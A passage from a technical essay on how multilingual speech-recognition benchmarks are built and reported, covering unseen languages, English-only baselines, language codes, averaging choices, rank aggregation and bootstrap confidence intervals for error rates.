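| Accents and dialects | Seen | 28.0% | 102.6% |
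| Accents and dialects | Unseen | 59.9% | 157.7% |

Both models do much worse on unseen languages. Comparing the models with each other is harder because each has its own list of seen languages. OWSM's 26.0% could mean that it is better than Whisper at the same languages, or that its list contains easier ones. Scores on languages both models had seen would help distinguish these explanations. Training on a language also doesn't guarantee good results on its accents and dialects, since OWSM has a CER above 100% on varieties of languages it had seen.

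Whisper's scores on the main test are also hard to reconcile with its published overall CER of 43.2%. Its CERs of 40.7% on supported languages and 76.2% on unseen ones average to 43.2% only if unseen languages make up about 7% of the total. But the test has 149 languages and Whisper supports 99, so at least a third should be unseen. With a third unseen, Whisper's overall CER would be about 53%, almost ten points worse than OWSM's 43.0% instead of level with it. The overall figure may weight languages unequally, or one of the tables may contain a mistake.

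### English-only models as a floor

A CER of 50% on an unsupported language looks like partial success. PazaBench offers a good check on this impression, because 19 of its 52 models are ones that Muchai and colleagues class as English-only. These are some of the median error rates over the African languages:

| Model | Trained for | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-conformer | English | 49% | 111% |
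| data2vec-audio-large | English | 50% | 104% |
| hubert-large | English | 51% | 103% |
| Whisper large v3 | 99 languages | 81% | 98% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | About 100 languages | 88% | 124% |

Models trained only on English get a CER of about 50% on languages such as Luganda and Zulu but get almost no words right. Their CERs are far lower than Whisper's, even though Whisper was trained on a few of the languages in the benchmark.

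Muchai and colleagues attribute the moderate CERs to overlap with English words, but if that were the main reason, more whole words should be right. A likelier explanation is that these models assign letters to short slices of sound, so their output is a rough phonetic spelling of the speech. Suppose a speaker says the Swahili "ninakwenda sokoni leo" ("I am going to the market today") and the model outputs "nina quenda socony layo". The WER is 133%, but the output is only seven character edits from the reference, so the CER is 33%. Most Niger-Congo languages in the benchmark spell sounds fairly regularly, so a rough phonetic spelling has a good chance of getting many letters right.

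A multilingual model should therefore have to beat an English-only one before anyone says it recognises a language. On median CER, 21 of the 33 models that PazaBench classes as multilingual fail this test. Eleven of the twelve that pass are versions of Omnilingual ASR or MMS. The other, paza-Phi-4-MM, barely passes, with a median CER of 46% and a WER of 96%.

Each language should have its own floor because in Amharic, for instance, a multilingual model could beat an English-only one just by using the right script. Running a small English recogniser on every test set takes little compute. PazaBench includes one with 94 million parameters, which has a median CER of 53%.

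English-only models also affect comparisons between types of model. Muchai and colleagues compared encoder-only models with those built on large language models using Cliff's delta, which works on randomly chosen pairs of results, one from each group:

δ = P(encoder-only CER is higher) − P(encoder-only CER is lower)

A δ of zero means that neither group tends to do better. With all 52 models, δ was −0.09. Without the English-only models, it was −0.40, which means that if there were no ties, the encoder-only result would have the lower CER in 70% of pairs. Ten of the 16 encoder-only models were English-only, but only one of the 13 based on language models was. The near-zero δ for all 52 models therefore came largely from English recognisers with CERs around 50%.

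### Errors in support lists

All of this depends on knowing which languages each model supports, and published lists are often wrong. Muchai and colleagues class Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 as English-only and Canary-Qwen 2.5B as multilingual. Srivastav and colleagues list 25 languages for Parakeet and one for Canary-Qwen. They also report good results for Parakeet in German, French and three other European languages, so it isn't English-only. The previous version of Parakeet was English-only, which may explain the mix-up.

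These two mistakes have limited consequences. Parakeet has the lowest median CER in PazaBench's English-only group, at 48%, so removing it raises the group's minimum by one percentage point. Canary-Qwen matters more for the comparison of model types. Cliff's delta calculated from the models' published medians is −0.21 for the multilingual group as printed and −0.14 without Canary-Qwen. One misplaced model therefore accounts for a third of the gap on this measure, which is much cruder than the one in the paper.

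SimbaBench's list has errors in both directions for SeamlessM4T's African languages as well, judging by the scores:

| Language | Marked as supported by SeamlessM4T | WER on its two test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | No | 15.86% and 25.00% |
| Xhosa | Yes | 140.48% and 246.81% |
| Swati | No | 139.27% and 247.32% |

SeamlessM4T's lowest WER in the benchmark is 15.86%, on Swahili, so the model must have learned that language. But on Xhosa it does no better than on closely related Swati, which it doesn't support. One possible reason is that SeamlessM4T is mainly a translation system, and may be able to translate speech in a language into English without being able to write that language. In that case, a list of languages supported for speech input would be the wrong one to use for a transcription benchmark.

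A builder should take each model's list of supported languages from the developer's documentation for the exact version tested, and check that the list refers to transcription. The scores can then reveal mistakes in the list. The builder should recheck an unsupported language if the model's WER on it is 16%, and a supported one if the model performs no better on it than an English recogniser. But a bad score alone isn't a reason to move a language to the unsupported list, because then no model would be penalised for doing badly on a language it is supposed to support.

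### Languages withheld on purpose

A developer can measure performance on new languages more cleanly by withholding some from training. Keren and colleagues did this with 32 languages. They chose them at random, but in such a way that half were high-resource languages found in several corpora and half were low-resource. They then trained ordinary models and models that receive a few transcribed recordings in the test language as examples. These are the CERs on the withheld languages and on the other languages in two corpora:

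| Model | Examples given | Withheld languages | FLEURS, other languages | Common Voice, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0 | 26.3% | 8.5% | 15.4% |
| LLM version | 0 | 31.0% | 7.6% | 15.5% |
| LLM version trained to use examples | 5 | 17.6% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| LLM version trained to use examples | 10 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 10.3% |

The LLM version's CER fell from 31.0% without examples to 14.4% with them. The paper reports a fall from 26.3%, but that figure comes from a CTC model, so the LLM version without examples is the closer comparison. The drop from 31.0% still reflects both the examples and a different training method.

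The model uses the examples. In a second experiment, with another 32 withheld languages including English and Spanish, Keren and colleagues tried several ways of choosing five examples. Random examples gave an error rate of 24.4% on FLEURS, and examples similar in meaning to the test recording gave 23.5%. As a check, they also supplied the test recording itself with its correct transcript, five times over. The error rate fell only to 16.4%, so the model doesn't simply copy the transcripts it is given. With random examples, its English output was partly correct, with spellings such as "stoedents" for "students" and "partisipate" for "participate".

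Results will probably be worse on a language that is new to speech technology than on the 32 withheld languages, for two reasons. First, the withheld languages had no transcripts in training, but the speech encoder had already learned from untranscribed audio in more than 1,600 languages, and the paper doesn't report retraining it without the 32. Second, half of the withheld languages were high-resource languages, such as German, which often have close relatives in the training data.

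Another experiment in the same paper was less encouraging. Keren and colleagues trained a model without the recordings newly collected for the project, which include more natural and noisy speech. On languages found only in those recordings, this model's CER was 47.0%, compared with 22.6% for a model trained on them. But on 13 languages that also had transcribed speech from other sources, the first model's CER was still 39.5%, compared with 11.5% for the second. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from unfamiliar recordings, so a test on withheld languages should include some languages the model knows, recorded in the same way.

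When a benchmark includes a model that uses examples, the builder should report how many examples the model received and how they were chosen, since the other models received none. The comparison is still useful to a community that can transcribe ten recordings, as long as the examples come from outside the test set.

### Which language code to use

Many models take a language code as input but have none for languages they don't support. Elmadany and colleagues don't report which code they gave Whisper for unsupported languages, and Muchai and colleagues say only that they took codes from each model's own list. MMS needs a language's adapter to run, so evaluators have to choose one.

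Letting the model identify the language is the most natural choice where possible, because a user without a suitable language code would do the same. For an unsupported language, the model's guess will always be wrong because it can only pick from its own list. In the ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge, Whisper identified the right language only 42.3% of the time across supported and unsupported languages. The wrong guess can also change from one recording to the next, which can change the script of the transcript.

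Setting the model to a related language's code keeps the output more consistent. For example, a model set to Zulu might produce usable output for Xhosa speakers. The code should belong to a language with the same script and similar spelling, which isn't always the closest relative.

Omnilingual ASR has a better solution, which is to reserve a code for "unknown language". Keren and colleagues used this code for part of the training, which prepared the model to work without a specific language.

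Models that take written instructions will accept the name of any language, even one absent from their training data, but naming the language doesn't reliably help. For LoASR-Bench, Chen and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni on 22 languages with and without the language's name in the instruction. Including the name lowered the reported average error rate only from 29% to 27%. Error rates fell for 11 languages and rose for the other 11, although the researchers write that most languages benefited. Some of the changes were large, with the error rate falling from 71% to 19% on Telugu and rising from 8% to 57% on Hungarian.

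The builder should therefore set a rule for choosing the language code before scoring anything. A sensible rule is to use the "unknown" setting if the model has one, and otherwise let the model identify the language. If the model requires a code, a speaker or linguist can suggest two or three related languages, and the builder can test those on development recordings to choose one. The results should list the code used for every unsupported language. Trying all of Whisper's 99 codes on the test recordings and keeping the lowest error rate would make the model look better than it is, because users couldn't choose a code that way without already having the transcripts.

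## Reporting by dataset, by language or as one average

A benchmark that runs 50 models on 60 dataset-language pairs produces 3,000 error rates. Most readers want one number per model, which can be calculated in several reasonable ways. The choice of method can change which model scores better, even when every individual error rate is correct.

### Three averages

For each dataset-language pair, let E be the number of errors, N the number of reference words (or characters, for CER) and r = E/N the error rate. With P pairs and L languages, the three usual averages are

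Pooled average = ΣE / ΣN

Macro-average over pairs = (1/P) × Σr

Macro-average over languages = (1/L) × Σm

where m is the mean of r across the corpora of one language. All three are weighted averages of the same scores, and only the weights differ.

Suppose a benchmark has two corpora for language X and one for language Y:

| | X, large corpus | X, small corpus | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference words | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
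| WER of model A | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| WER of model B | 15% | 25% | 28% |
| Weight in the pooled average | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Weight in the average over pairs | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Weight in the average over languages | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Model A makes 900 + 500 + 2,000 = 3,400 errors in 20,000 words, and model B makes 1,350 + 250 + 2,800 = 4,400. The averages are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
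| Pooled | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| Over pairs | 26.7% | 22.7% |
| Over languages | 25.0% | 24.0% |

Model A wins the pooled average because its one bad score is on the smallest corpus, which has a weight of only 5%. Model B wins both macro-averages, where that corpus counts for much more.

Even "average over languages" can mean two things. Shi and colleagues average the corpora within each language first, as in the formula above. In their test on withheld languages, Keren and colleagues instead calculate one overall error rate per language from all its recordings, then average those rates. Under that rule, model A has a WER of 14% on language X and model B has 16%, so model A wins again, by 17% to 22%. (These match the pooled averages only because both languages have 10,000 words.)

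The pooled average is roughly the share of words in the whole collection that a model gets wrong. It works well when the collection resembles the speech that users will want transcribed, which is rarely true of a benchmark assembled from whatever corpora exist. The average over languages is better for a claim about how well a model serves many languages. Its main drawback is noise, because a language with 21 test recordings counts as much as one with thousands. The average over pairs is simple, but it gives a language more weight just because more people have recorded it.

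### The weights in real benchmarks

PazaBench shows how far the weights can diverge. These are the shares of its six corpora, calculated from the counts that Muchai and colleagues give:

| Corpus | Share of recordings | Share of pairs | Recordings per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 39% | 38% | 3,415 |
| NaijaVoices | 29% | 5% | 19,176 |
| African Next Voices, Kenya | 12% | 8% | 4,902 |
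| African Next Voices, South Africa | 11% | 10% | 3,615 |
| FLEURS | 6% | 33% | 641 |
| ALFFA | 2% | 5% | 1,450 |

NaijaVoices covers three languages and FLEURS covers 20. If every recording counted equally, Hausa in NaijaVoices would have about 30 times the weight of a typical language in FLEURS. A true pooled average counts words rather than recordings, and FLEURS sentences are fairly long, so FLEURS's share would be somewhat higher than 6%. Muchai and colleagues avoid this imbalance by ranking models by medians.

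Pooling would also distort a benchmark built from Common Voice alone. Elmadany and colleagues took 1,844 hours of African speech from Common Voice, of which 1,354 are in Kinyarwanda. If the test set were a random tenth of the 1,844 hours, the pooled error rate would mostly reflect performance on Kinyarwanda.

The Open ASR Leaderboard sorts models by their average WER over test sets. The English test sets range from 3 hours of TED talks to 100 hours of financial meetings, according to Srivastav and colleagues. Financial meetings make up 58% of the audio, so they would dominate a pooled score, but in the leaderboard's average they count for one eighth, like every other test set. Two of the eight come from the same audiobook corpus, LibriSpeech, which its creators divided into cleaner and noisier recordings, so LibriSpeech gets a quarter of the total weight.

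SimbaBench has a similar imbalance. Ten South African languages supply 21 of the 55 test sets in its full results table, so they have 38% of the weight in an average over pairs. In an average over languages they would have 24%, since the table lists 42 languages if the Twi varieties count separately. These are the average WERs of three models under both rules, recalculated from the full table:

| | MMS | Simba-M | Simba-S |
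|---|---|---|---|
| Over pairs | 76.0% | 48.1% | 43.0% |
| Over languages | 79.0% | 52.0% | 48.2% |

The order stays the same, but Simba-S loses about a quarter of its lead over Simba-M. Simba-S does particularly well on most of the South African test sets, and the average over pairs counts nearly all of those languages twice.

### Reporting every dataset

Elmadany and colleagues give two reasons for scoring each dataset separately. The results can be compared with earlier work, much of which reports on a single corpus, and they show which datasets are difficult. For instance, an average over both South African corpora would hide the gap between telephone and broadband recordings. Separate scores also let readers calculate any average they prefer, as in the table above.

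The drawback of a full table is its size. SimbaBench's has 55 rows and nine models, with a WER and a CER for each model in each row, which makes 990 numbers. Few people will read them all, and the table doesn't give an overall ranking, because no model is best in every row.

Printing only a few rows can be worse than printing none. The main text of the SimbaBench paper shows five of the 55 rows, taken from the beginning and end of the alphabet. The average WER on these rows is 26.5% for Simba-M, 27.1% for Simba-W (the fine-tuned Whisper) and 33.7% for Simba-S. Simba-S has the lowest average WER on the whole benchmark, but one of the five rows is Zulu telephone speech, where it failed badly. The paper prints the overall average directly below these rows, so a careful reader won't be misled.

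Srivastav and colleagues print condensed tables because their full results are too long for a paper. They keep the rest online, where readers can sort by any dataset. This is probably the best compromise, provided that old versions of the online table remain available.

A published list of pairs also helps readers check a benchmark. Muchai and colleagues give 60 pairs in their main text and 61 in an appendix. The second figure is probably right, because they report 3,168 individual results and 52 models on 60 pairs could produce at most 3,120. But their table of corpora adds up to 60, and without a list readers can't tell which pair is missing.

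### How a mean can mislead

On the 81 FLEURS languages that Whisper supports, the smallest Omnilingual model has a mean CER 10.8 points lower than Whisper large v3, but it has the lower CER in only 37 languages. The difference in means adds up to 875 points over 81 languages. Since all of it must come from those 37, the Omnilingual model's lead on them must average at least about 24 points. Whisper has the lower CER in most of the other 44, presumably by much smaller margins.

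A developer who wants one model for all 81 languages should choose the Omnilingual model, because Whisper would be unusable in many of them. For a developer who needs only one of those languages, Whisper is slightly more likely than not to be the better choice.

Averaging over corpora can hide a reversal too. Keren and colleagues compared the largest Omnilingual model with Whisper on the audiobooks in MLS, where Whisper had the lower mean CER (2.0% against 2.4%). MLS covers only eight languages, so it would have had a weight of 3.5% in an average over all 231 pairs in the comparison, and that average would not have shown Whisper's advantage on MLS.

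### Two models with the same mean

Other summaries avoid some of these problems, but each has its own. A pair of results from *WaxalNet* makes the differences easy to see. On the 16 languages that both models cover, MMS and the 7-billion-parameter version of Omnilingual ASR have the same mean WER, 47.8%. The other rows below come from the published scores for each language:

| Summary over 16 languages | MMS | Omnilingual ASR |
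|---|---|---|
| Mean WER | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Median WER | 50.5% | 48.4% |
| Languages with the lower WER | 6 | 10 |
| Languages with a WER under 35% | 5 | 4 |
| Languages with a WER under 50% | 7 | 9 |
| Mean WER of the three worst languages | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Standard deviation between languages | 13.0 points | 15.2 points |

Much of the disagreement comes from Sidama, an Ethiopian language on which MMS has a WER of 33.8% and Omnilingual ASR has 72.7%. Without Sidama, Omnilingual ASR's mean would be 2.6 points lower than MMS's.

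The **median** is the middle score, so one very bad score, like Sidama's, barely affects it. This makes it attractive for benchmarks where some error rates exceed 1,000%. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), an analysis of how developers could use training to raise their models' ranking, notes the criticisms that the median discards a lot of information and that many models can share the same one. On PazaBench, for example, three versions of Omnilingual ASR all have a median CER of 10%.

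The median also changes what developers gain from improving a model. An improvement in any language helps the mean, but a developer trying to beat a rival's median gains only from languages whose CER falls from above that median to below it. Reducing the CER in the worst language from 90% to 40% would make no difference if the median is 10%. This is a serious drawback for a benchmark meant to encourage work on neglected languages, because a model can fail completely in almost half of the languages without any effect on its median.

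A win rate counts the languages on which one model has a lower error rate than another, so every language has equal weight, whatever the scale of its error rates. This helps when languages have different scripts, because two models' CERs can be compared on the same Amharic recordings even though a CER in Amharic can't be compared with one in Swahili. But a lead of 0.3 points counts as much as one of 39. Omnilingual ASR's win over MMS on Luganda, with an error rate of 31.9% against 32.2%, cancels out its loss on Sidama.

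The result also depends on the choice of languages. The largest Omnilingual model beats Whisper in 65 of the 81 FLEURS languages, or 80%. Keren and colleagues report that it wins in 24 of the 34 that are among the world's 50 most spoken languages, or 71%. That leaves 41 wins in the other 47, or 87%.

Keren and colleagues summarize Omnilingual ASR's results by the share of languages that meet a CER threshold. The largest version has a CER of 10% or less in 1,237 of 1,570 languages, or 78%. This measure is easy to understand and comes closest to showing how many languages a model works in. It also keeps a few terrible scores from dominating the result.

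Counting the languages under a threshold doesn't show how far each one is from it, and Keren and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is very coarse. The Atlantic-Congo and Mesoamerican groups both have 72% of their languages under the threshold, but their mean CERs are 9.3% and 7.8%. The choice of threshold can also change which model ranks first. In the WaxalNet example, MMS has more languages under 35% than Omnilingual ASR but fewer under 50%.

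The 78% also depends on which languages are included. It leaves out 106 languages that Keren and colleagues couldn't assign to any of 14 language groups. Their results by amount of training data cover 1,676 languages, and 1,272 of these (76%) have a CER below 10%. If both counts use the same scores, only about a third of the 106 omitted languages are below that threshold.

Shi and colleagues report each model's CER on its worst language, to encourage developers not to neglect any language. In their comparison of ways to build a recogniser on top of existing speech encoders, the system with the lowest mean CER (16.6%) had a CER of 69.8% on its worst language. Another system had a higher mean CER (20.4%) but a lower CER on its worst language (61.5%).

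Ranking models by their score on a single worst language is unreliable. That language was usually Lao or Min Nan Chinese, and a faulty transcript file in one of those, or repetition loops in a model's output, could decide the result. One version of OWSM had a CER of 337.6% on its worst language. For the ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge, Chen and colleagues switched to the mean score on each model's 15 worst languages, which is more stable.

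The Challenge results are a good argument for publishing such a score. The best submission lowered the mean CER by 19.3 points from the 40.2% of XEUS, the organisers' best baseline. The best improvement on the 15 worst languages was only 4.1 points, from 82.5%. The mean therefore improved almost entirely because of languages that already had lower error rates.

The standard deviation measures how much a model's error rates vary between languages, and Chen and colleagues count a lower value as better. But a model that is equally bad in every language has a standard deviation of zero. Among their seven baselines built on pre-trained speech encoders, XLSR-53 has the lowest standard deviation, 19.4 points, with a mean CER of 51.9%. XEUS has a higher standard deviation, 25.2 points, but a lower mean CER, 40.2%, and most people would rather use it. The standard deviation is useful alongside a mean,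 but it shouldn't count toward a model's ranking.

### Average ranks in the ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge

Chen and colleagues combined six measures by ranking the models on each one and averaging the ranks. Three of the measures are CERs, for the main test, the 15 worst languages, and accents and dialects. The other three are the standard deviation and, for each of the two tests, the accuracy of language identification.

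Their reason was that the measures have different ranges. Among the seven baselines, the CER on the worst languages varies by 40 points and the CER on accents and dialects by 13, so in a plain average the worst languages would have about three times as much influence as accents and dialects. The table compares the two methods, recalculated from the published scores. Accuracies are subtracted from 100 so that lower is always better, and models with tied scores share the average of their ranks.

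| Model | Mean of raw scores | Position | Average rank | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XEUS | 51.10 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| w2v-BERT | 54.27 | 2 | 2.33 | 2 |
| XLS-R 1B | 59.87 | 3 | 4.25 | 4 |
| XLS-R 300M | 60.02 | 4 | 4.50 | 6 |
| MMS 1B | 60.05 | 5 | 4.00 | 3 |
| XLSR-53 | 61.00 | 6 | 4.25 | 5 |
| WavLM | 71.38 | 7 | 6.67 | 7 |

The top two and last places don't change, but MMS rises from fifth to third. It comes sixth of seven on three of the measures: the main CER, the worst languages and the standard deviation. Its good results on language identification and on accents and dialects make up for this. The main CER alone, where XLSR-53 comes third, would be a better guide for someone who wanted a transcript in as many languages as possible.

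Chen and colleagues also support using ranks by comparing two ways to average the raw scores. One averages all six measures directly. The other averages the measures within each of three categories, then averages the three results. They report that the ranking shifted significantly between the two. But each category has exactly two measures, so both methods should give identical results. The shift must come from some step that the paper doesn't describe, so it is weak evidence for using ranks. The argument about ranges doesn't depend on this comparison.

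Average ranks ignore the size of the gap between two models' scores. XEUS beats w2v-BERT by 6.5 points on the main CER and loses to it by 0.2 points on language identification, but each difference counts as one place in the ranking.

A model's average rank also depends on which other models take part. WavLM, an English-only encoder, comes last in the table but beats XLSR-53 at identifying languages in both tests. If the organisers had left WavLM out, XLSR-53 would have gained a place on both measures, and its average rank would have improved from 4.25 to 3.92. MMS beats WavLM on everything, so it would have stayed at 4.00, and XLSR-53 would have taken third place ahead of it. Average ranks therefore lack the property that voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

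*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applied several voting rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two benchmarks of English language understanding. The rankings depended on the rule, and the human baseline on GLUE rose by up to 13 places.

Average win rates have the same weakness. If M models take part and a model's average rank is R, its average win rate against all the others is

W = 1 − (R − 1) / (M − 1)

as *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, shows. With seven models, XEUS's average rank of 2.00 corresponds to a win rate of 83%. The two measures always put models in the same order, so a builder gains nothing by reporting both. A win rate against one fixed opponent, like Whisper in Keren and colleagues' comparison, doesn't change when other models join.

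Rescaling the scores equalises their ranges but preserves the relative size of the gaps. *ML-SUPERB* (Shi, Berrebbi and colleagues, 2023), the original version of this benchmark, set a simple baseline to 0 and the best model to 1,000. On multilingual recognition with ten minutes of training data per language and corpus, the baseline had a CER of 62.4% and the best model 29.2%. A model with a CER of 39.8% closed 22.6 of the 33.2 percentage points between them, or 68%, which is worth 681 points on the rescaled measure. But this method also depends on which models are included. If a new model reached 15%, the same 39.8% would be worth only 477 points.

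### Measuring how well a language is supported

Muchai and colleagues compare languages as well as models, by taking the median CER of all 52 models for each language. They describe languages with a low median as the most supported and those with a high median as the least supported.

With 52 models, the median lies between the 26th and 27th best. Only the 11 versions of Omnilingual ASR and MMS do well on PazaBench, so the models near the median usually can't transcribe the language being tested, and the median mostly measures how close their output gets to the correct transcript by chance.

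Suppose 20 of the 52 models transcribe language P with a CER of 5%, and the other 32 write it in the wrong alphabet, with a CER of 95%. Language Q uses Latin letters and regular spelling, so all 52 models have a CER of 45% on it, even though none has learned it. The median CER is then 95% for P and 45% for Q, which makes Q look better supported, although only speakers of P have a working recogniser.

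Something like this seems to have happened with Arabic, which has the highest median CER in PazaBench, over 90%. But GigaSpeechBench measured a WER of 11% for Whisper on the formal Arabic in FLEURS. Afrikaans has a median WER of 96% in PazaBench, although SeamlessM4T had a WER of 20% on the Common Voice recordings in SimbaBench.

When Muchai and colleagues left out the English-only models, the gap between the most and least supported languages became slightly smaller but remained significant. Leaving them out doesn't solve the problem, because the median of the remaining 33 models is the 17th best, still well outside the leading 11. The median also depends on how many versions of a model people have published. Judging by their names, 18 of the 52 models are Whisper or smaller, faster or fine-tuned versions of it, so Whisper's weaknesses strongly affect every language's median.

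The lowest error rate that any model achieves in a language would be a better measure of support, since speakers can choose the best model. The number of developers with a model under some threshold, such as a CER of 10%, would also help by showing whether speakers depend on a single company. Both are easy to calculate from PazaBench's existing results.

### A reporting format

The full table should have one row per dataset-language pair, with the number of test recordings and, for each model, the error rate and whether it supports the language. *WaxalNet* comes close to this. It prints the number of test recordings for each language and "n/a" where a model doesn't support one. The rows below rearrange some of its results by pair, with WERs for three models:

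| Language | Corpus | Recordings | MMS | Omnilingual ASR, 1B CTC | Omnilingual ASR, 7B LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | WAXAL | 3,420 | 50.5% | 43.2% | 34.1% |
| Amharic | FLEURS | 300 | 27.7% | 37.9% | 15.9% |
| Dagbani | WAXAL | 1,838 | not supported | 78.0% | 59.3% |
| Luganda | WAXAL | 601 | 32.2% | 43.3% | 31.9% |
| Luganda | FLEURS | 300 | 41.1% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| **Average over shared languages** | | | 37.9% | 42.3% | 30.9% |
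| **Average over all three languages** | | | none | 54.2% | 40.4% |

A full table should also show that the 7B model ran on only 500 of the WAXAL recordings in each language. MMS has no score for Dagbani because it has no adapter for that language.

The average over shared languages gives Amharic and Luganda equal weight and leaves out Dagbani for every model. If the 7B model's average included Dagbani, its 40.4% on three languages would look worse than MMS's 37.9% on two, although MMS does worse on the same recordings.

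WaxalNet reports an average only for models that cover all 19 of its languages. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), on Alibaba's recogniser, states the same rule before presenting its results. Under this rule, the previous version of the recogniser gets no average on Common Voice because one score, for Portuguese, is missing. A second average, over only the languages with scores for every model, would keep such a model in the comparison.

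The same report shows why per-language results are still useful alongside averages. On nine FLEURS languages, a Microsoft system has the lowest mean error rate, at 3.25%, against 3.85% for Alibaba's new model and 4.94% for its previous one. But Alibaba's previous model is the best of all the systems on Spanish and Portuguese.

The builder should choose the main summary before seeing any results. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) compares four common choices: the mean, the median, the mean rank and the number of times a method comes first. A team that tries all four and reports the one that favours its own model will usually make that model look better than it should. In the example at the start of this section, the developers of both models could honestly claim to have won, model A's by reporting a pooled average and model B's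 by reporting a macro-average.

PazaBench has a milder problem. Its paper ranks models by median, while Microsoft Research orders model families on the live leaderboard by average performance across languages. If the two orders differ, readers can't tell whether the models, the languages or the summary statistic changed.

For a benchmark of many low-resource languages, a sensible default is to average CER across each language's corpora, then across the languages that all the compared systems support. Reporting the number of languages on which each system beats one named baseline alongside this mean would reveal a case like Whisper and the smallest Omnilingual model. The builder should also release the table as a data file with the error counts and reference lengths for each pair. Readers would then need only a few minutes to calculate a pooled average or one weighted by each language's number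 of speakers.

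## Sampling error and whether a difference is real

A benchmark scores models on one sample of speech, and another sample would give different scores. A model can have a small lead by chance, because of which recordings are in a language's test set or which languages are in the benchmark.

### Ten minutes of speech

The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge tests each language on about ten minutes of audio, and Chen and colleagues report the results without margins of error. At 120 words a minute, ten minutes of speech contain N = 1,200 words. If a model gets each word wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the 95% margin of error is

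1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

For a WER of 30%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,200) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points either way. The formula ignores inserted words. The Challenge uses CER, which has more units to count, but errors in neighbouring characters usually occur together, so the extra units add little information.

Word errors aren't independent either. If someone has an unfamiliar accent or sits far from the microphone, a model will probably get many of that person's words wrong. This multiplies the variance by

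1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of words per speaker and ρ is the correlation between errors on two words from the same speaker. Suppose ten people say 120 words each. A correlation of only 0.025 gives 1 + 119 × 0.025, or about 4. The margin grows with the square root of the variance, so it doubles to 5.2 points. The table shows both margins for other amounts of audio, assuming that the number of speakers grows in proportion.

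| Test audio | Words | Margin if errors were independent | Margin with four times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes (roughly the Twi test set in Common Voice 24) | 180 | 6.7 points | 13.4 points |
| 10 minutes | 1,200 | 2.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 30 minutes | 3,600 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 hours | 21,600 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

Adding speakers reduces the margin of error much more than recording the same people for longer. Four times as many speakers would cut it from 5.2 to 2.6 points, while four times as many words from the same ten speakers would cut it only to 4.7.

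### The bootstrap

In practice nobody knows ρ in advance. The bootstrap avoids having to estimate it by drawing many new test sets from the existing one and measuring how much the score varies between them:

1. For each recording, store the speaker, the number of errors and the number of reference words.
2. Draw speakers at random until there are as many as in the original test set. Put each one back after drawing, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
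3. Add up the errors and words of the drawn speakers and calculate the WER.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times.
5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% confidence interval.

In 2004, Bisani and Ney described a bootstrap for speech recognition that resamples individual recordings. RWTH Aachen's *BootLog* is a free command-line tool for this method. Resampling recordings keeps the words of each recording together but treats two recordings of the same person as unrelated. Liu and Peng proposed resampling whole blocks instead, such as all the recordings of one speaker or one conversation, in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019).

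They tested the ordinary and blockwise bootstraps on simulated errors for two systems with true WERs of 10.0% and 9.5%. When errors were independent, both methods gave intervals that contained the true difference about 94 to 95% of the time, as they should. When errors were strongly correlated within blocks of 30 recordings, the blockwise intervals still contained the true difference 95.9% of the time, but the ordinary ones did so only 41.2% of the time. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 lowered the ordinary bootstrap's figure to 78.1%.

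On real speech, drawing blocks instead of recordings multiplied the variance of the difference between two systems by about 2.5 for everyday conversations and 5.2 for meetings, so the fourfold increase in the ten-minute example is realistic.

The bootstrap is less reliable with few speakers. If five speakers each contribute the same amount of speech, a standard calculation for small samples gives an interval about 60% wider than the bootstrap's. With only one speaker, the builder can resample recording sessions instead, but the interval won't account for differences between speakers. In a small corpus, those differences can exceed 50 points of WER, as Liu and colleagues found for Fongbe.

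The builder should state in the results what they resampled. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation systems, does this well. It resamples individual clips and states that its intervals describe variation between messages, not speakers. Its language sets have 20 clips each, and it treats differences of a few points within these sets as chance.

### Two models on the same recordings

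Two models usually find the same speakers difficult, so the difference between their scores varies less than either score. Suppose six people say 200 words each:

| Speaker | Errors by model A | Errors by model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| 2 | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| 3 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| 4 | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 6 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 360 (30%) | 324 (27%) | 36 (3 points) |

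One bootstrap draw might contain speakers 1, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 6. Model A then has 390 errors and model B has 356, a difference of 2.8 points. Both models must be scored on the same draws, since separate draws would give one of them easier speakers by chance. After many draws, the interval is about 21% to 40% for model A and 19% to 36% for model B. The interval for the difference is 1.8 to 4.2 points, which excludes zero because B made fewer errors than A for every speaker. With so few speakers, a safer interval is about 1.2 to 4.8 points. This also excludes zero, so the models' separate intervals can overlap almost completely without the models being equally good.

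Liu and Peng (2022), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, compared two systems on the English audiobook corpus LibriSpeech. These are the 95% intervals for the WER of system A and for how much lower system B's WER was:

| Quantity | Recordings | Result | Drawing recordings | Drawing speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER of system A | Cleaner | 3.77% | 3.54 to 4.00 | 3.33 to 4.23 |
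| WER of system A | Noisier | 10.10% | 9.66 to 10.53 | 8.40 to 12.20 |
| B's advantage, in points | Cleaner | 0.52 | 0.35 to 0.67 | 0.32 to 0.71 |
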